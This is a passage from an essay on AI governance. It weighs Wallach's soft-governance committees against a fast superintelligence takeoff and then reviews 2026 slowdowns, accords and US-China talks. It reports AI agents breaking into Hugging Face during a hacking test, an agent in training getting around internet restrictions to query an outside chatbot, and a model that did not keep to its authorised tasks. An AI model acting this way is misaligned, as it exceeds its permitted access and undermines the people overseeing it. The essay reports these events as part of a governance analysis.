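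The speed matters a great deal for a committee. One that meets every three months would meet about 40 times during the decade that Hall expected between the first self-improving AIs and much more capable ones. If the change took ten days, the chance of a scheduled meeting during it would be only about 11 per cent. The committee could call an emergency meeting, but only if somebody noticed what was happening and persuaded the members that it was real.

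Wallach's flu example is the best answer to this. A pandemic also spreads faster than a government can write laws, so the authorities built their warning systems in advance. Companies and governments could likewise agree, before any takeoff, on which laboratory results should stop the work. Gordon reports that Bostrom also wanted a group of able people to think systematically about superintelligence beforehand. So Wallach and Bostrom both want a standing body of wise people, though they would start it on different subjects.

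Flu planners also had advantages that people preparing for superintelligence lack. They could study the 1918 pandemic, and viruses don't change their behaviour because someone is watching. When COVID-19 came, the preparations did not prevent millions of deaths, but people survived, learned and produced vaccines. Humanity might not recover from a superintelligence that went wrong.

Soft governance can also fail badly when a single breach is enough to cause a catastrophe, even if it works well for harms that add up. Suppose ten companies fly drones and each has a 95 per cent chance of keeping to a voluntary privacy code. On average, the code prevents about 95 per cent of the harm. Now suppose ten companies are developing AI and any one of them could cause a catastrophe by ignoring the rules. If each again has a 95 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all ten comply is only about 60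 per cent.

Wallach doubts that inspectors could enforce a treaty on autonomous weapons, because the difference between a legal and an illegal weapon might be a few lines of code added after the inspection. Most software can also be changed after an inspection, including an AI that its makers have allowed to modify itself. Laws and inspections might work better for the large computing centres that train such systems, because they are harder to hide than code.

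Wallach's committees could still help. If takeoff is slow, they would have time to learn, and slower development before takeoff would give people longer to prepare. But a committee that might get only one chance needs the authority to stop work while the evidence is still early and uncertain, and Wallach and Marchant designed theirs mainly to coordinate and persuade.

### The slowdowns of 2026

AI companies slowed down in 2026, though at first because of accidents. Between 11 and 13 July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were the likely attackers, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause, announced on 18 August, in part of the training of OpenAI's latest models.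 OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

The Hugging Face attack gave the companies a second try, which Wallach's approach requires. But OpenAI needed a week after the attack ended to identify its own agents, and it announced the pause more than a month after the attack. Although that is fast by the standards of regulation, it would be far too slow for a takeoff that lasts days.

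On 20 September, an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI then paused training and other tool-using work on its most capable models. It also shelved a release planned for October because the model had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

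On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI listed its three steps in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026) as outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Wallach had asked for much the same in 2015, when he wanted ethicists on design teams, committees to coordinate each field, and international coordination. A sceptic about the singularity can still have good reasons to want a slower pace. Wallach doubted that anyone could build a superintelligence, whereas Amodei wrote that AI was already starting to improve itself.

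The hard part is getting competitors to slow down together. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. But Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). A company can also change a voluntary rule just when the rule becomes hard to keep. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

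On 29 September 2026 President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The accord is soft governance, but it lacks much of what Wallach wanted to accompany it, such as respected outsiders to look for gaps and citizens to advise lawmakers. He also warned in his 2023 preface that leading companies might steer regulation in their own interest. The accord may still help if the auditors can see what happens inside the laboratories and publish what they find.

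Wallach has long argued for international oversight, and in 2024 he said he couldn't tell whether the United States and China really wanted it. On 25 September 2026 the US announced a continuing dialogue with China and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The channel could stop a small accident from turning into a conflict between them. To prevent an accident they couldn't recover from, they would also have to tell each other about dangerous experiments before running them.
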